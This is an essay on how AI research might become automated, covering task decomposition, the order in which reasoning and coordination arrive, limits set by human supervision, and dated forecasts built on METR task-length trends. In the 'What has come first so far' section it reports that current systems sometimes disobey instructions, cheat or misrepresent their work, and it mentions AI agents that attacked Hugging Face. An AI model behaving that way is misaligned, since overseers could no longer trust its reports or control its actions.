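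Dividing a problem into steps can help far more than repeatedly attempting the whole thing. Suppose a solution has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. An attempt at the whole problem succeeds one time in 100,000, so 100 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of solving it. If the laboratory can check each step before starting the next, it can spend up to 20 tries on each, which gives each step about an 88% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is then 0.88^5, or about 52%, in at most 100 tries. But someone has to find the right five steps, which may be the hardest part of an unsolved problem.

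Successful attempts can also improve the next model. Chan and colleagues describe how models for mathematics and programming generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. An answer that once took 20 tries and a check may later take one try. In fields with reliable checks, a single model can therefore gain an ability that at first depended on organising many attempts.

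### How the order would affect the speed of change

If expert-level reasoning comes first, a laboratory could have millions of capable copies and no good way to use most of them. Better organisation would then speed up research suddenly, because the copies would already exist. Suppose a laboratory can use only 10,000 copies until a new way of sharing results lets it use a million. If the parallelization penalty, λ, is 0.5, research immediately becomes ten times as fast. The idle copies might also help to design the new method.

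If coordination comes first, the early gains are more gradual. Agents take over work that is easy to divide and comes with tests, such as searching the literature or converting programs, while people still choose the research directions. But progress can later jump, because a laboratory whose agents already work together could put a better model into every position as soon as it was ready, with no recruitment and little retraining.

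In both cases, the size of the jump depends on how far ahead the first ability has got and how strictly the other limits research. If the two improve together, neither gets far ahead, so progress is smoother, though it may still be fast. For example, if research speed is the product of the two abilities and each new model raises both by 40%, research becomes almost twice as fast with every model.

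Agents could also reason and coordinate well but still be unable to work alone for long. The number of useful agents would then be limited by how much help people could give them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who can each handle 20 requests for help a day. If each agent needs help once a day, the laboratory can use 20,000 agents. If each needs help only once every five days, it can use 100,000. Buying more chips would add little until the agents became more reliable.

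Continual learning would matter a great deal in that case, since an agent that cannot retain corrections may need the same help repeatedly. In the December 2025 update to the AI Futures Model, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was unimpressed by most of the supposed limits of current AI methods, but he found limits in continual learning and data efficiency especially plausible.

### What has come first so far

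OpenAI's five levels put reasoning before agents, followed by invention and then organisation. Progress has not followed that order exactly. By September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved long-standing mathematical problems, which is a kind of invention, while OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with tasks of several hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work.

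Mathematics probably came early because a model can write a proof without managing anything outside its own text. Debugging a training run takes many actions, and each depends on how a complicated system responded to the previous one.

Agents could also coordinate to some extent before they were reliable individually. About 50 workflows rewrote Bun in July 2026, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in the same month. The present situation looks most like the case in which long unsupervised work lags behind, at least where computers can check the results. The evidence that AI can choose research directions and interpret open-ended results is much weaker, so we can't yet say that it has research-level reasoning in general.

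### Dated forecasts

| What would happen | Date | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|
| An automated coder replaces a leading project's coding staff | Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 (previously late 2029) |
| The same | Mid-2032 | Eli Lifland's median in December 2025 |
| OpenAI has a "legitimate AI researcher" made up of multiple agents | March 2028 | A company target, with people still setting the goals |
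| AI completes AI research projects that take a person months | Mid-2028 | Chan and colleagues' extrapolation of a recent trend |

The dates are close together, apart from Lifland's, but they refer to different milestones. An automated coder may still have poor research taste, and a system that can complete a long project may not be able to choose one. None of the forecasts gives a separate date for coordination, although OpenAI's target would require a lot of it.

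Lifland was also very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. With his settings, the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030. He added about a year and a half, mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. The project's later forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they can, which OpenAI did not do when it restricted work on Astra.

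Chan and colleagues base their date on METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete, which counts a task length as within reach if a model succeeds about half the time. They put the doubling time at about three months since 2024, compared with about seven months before. The result depends heavily on which rate continues. Starting from METR's minimum of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and allowing 26 months gives these lengths for mid-2028:

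| Doubling time | Length of task | Working months for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 6,500 hours | 39 |
| 4 months | About 1,450 hours | 9 |
| 7 months | About 210 hours | A little over 1 |

AI could therefore complete projects lasting several months by mid-2028 even if the doubling time rises to four months, but not if it returns to seven. AI Futures Project says that limits on chips, money or energy could slow the trend, while AI's help with research could speed it up. It also expects task lengths to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no maximum task length.

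A 50% success rate is also a low standard for unsupervised research. A laboratory can accept that rate if failures are obvious and the work is easy to redo. If it takes another month to discover that a month-long project went wrong, people will probably keep checking the work along the way.
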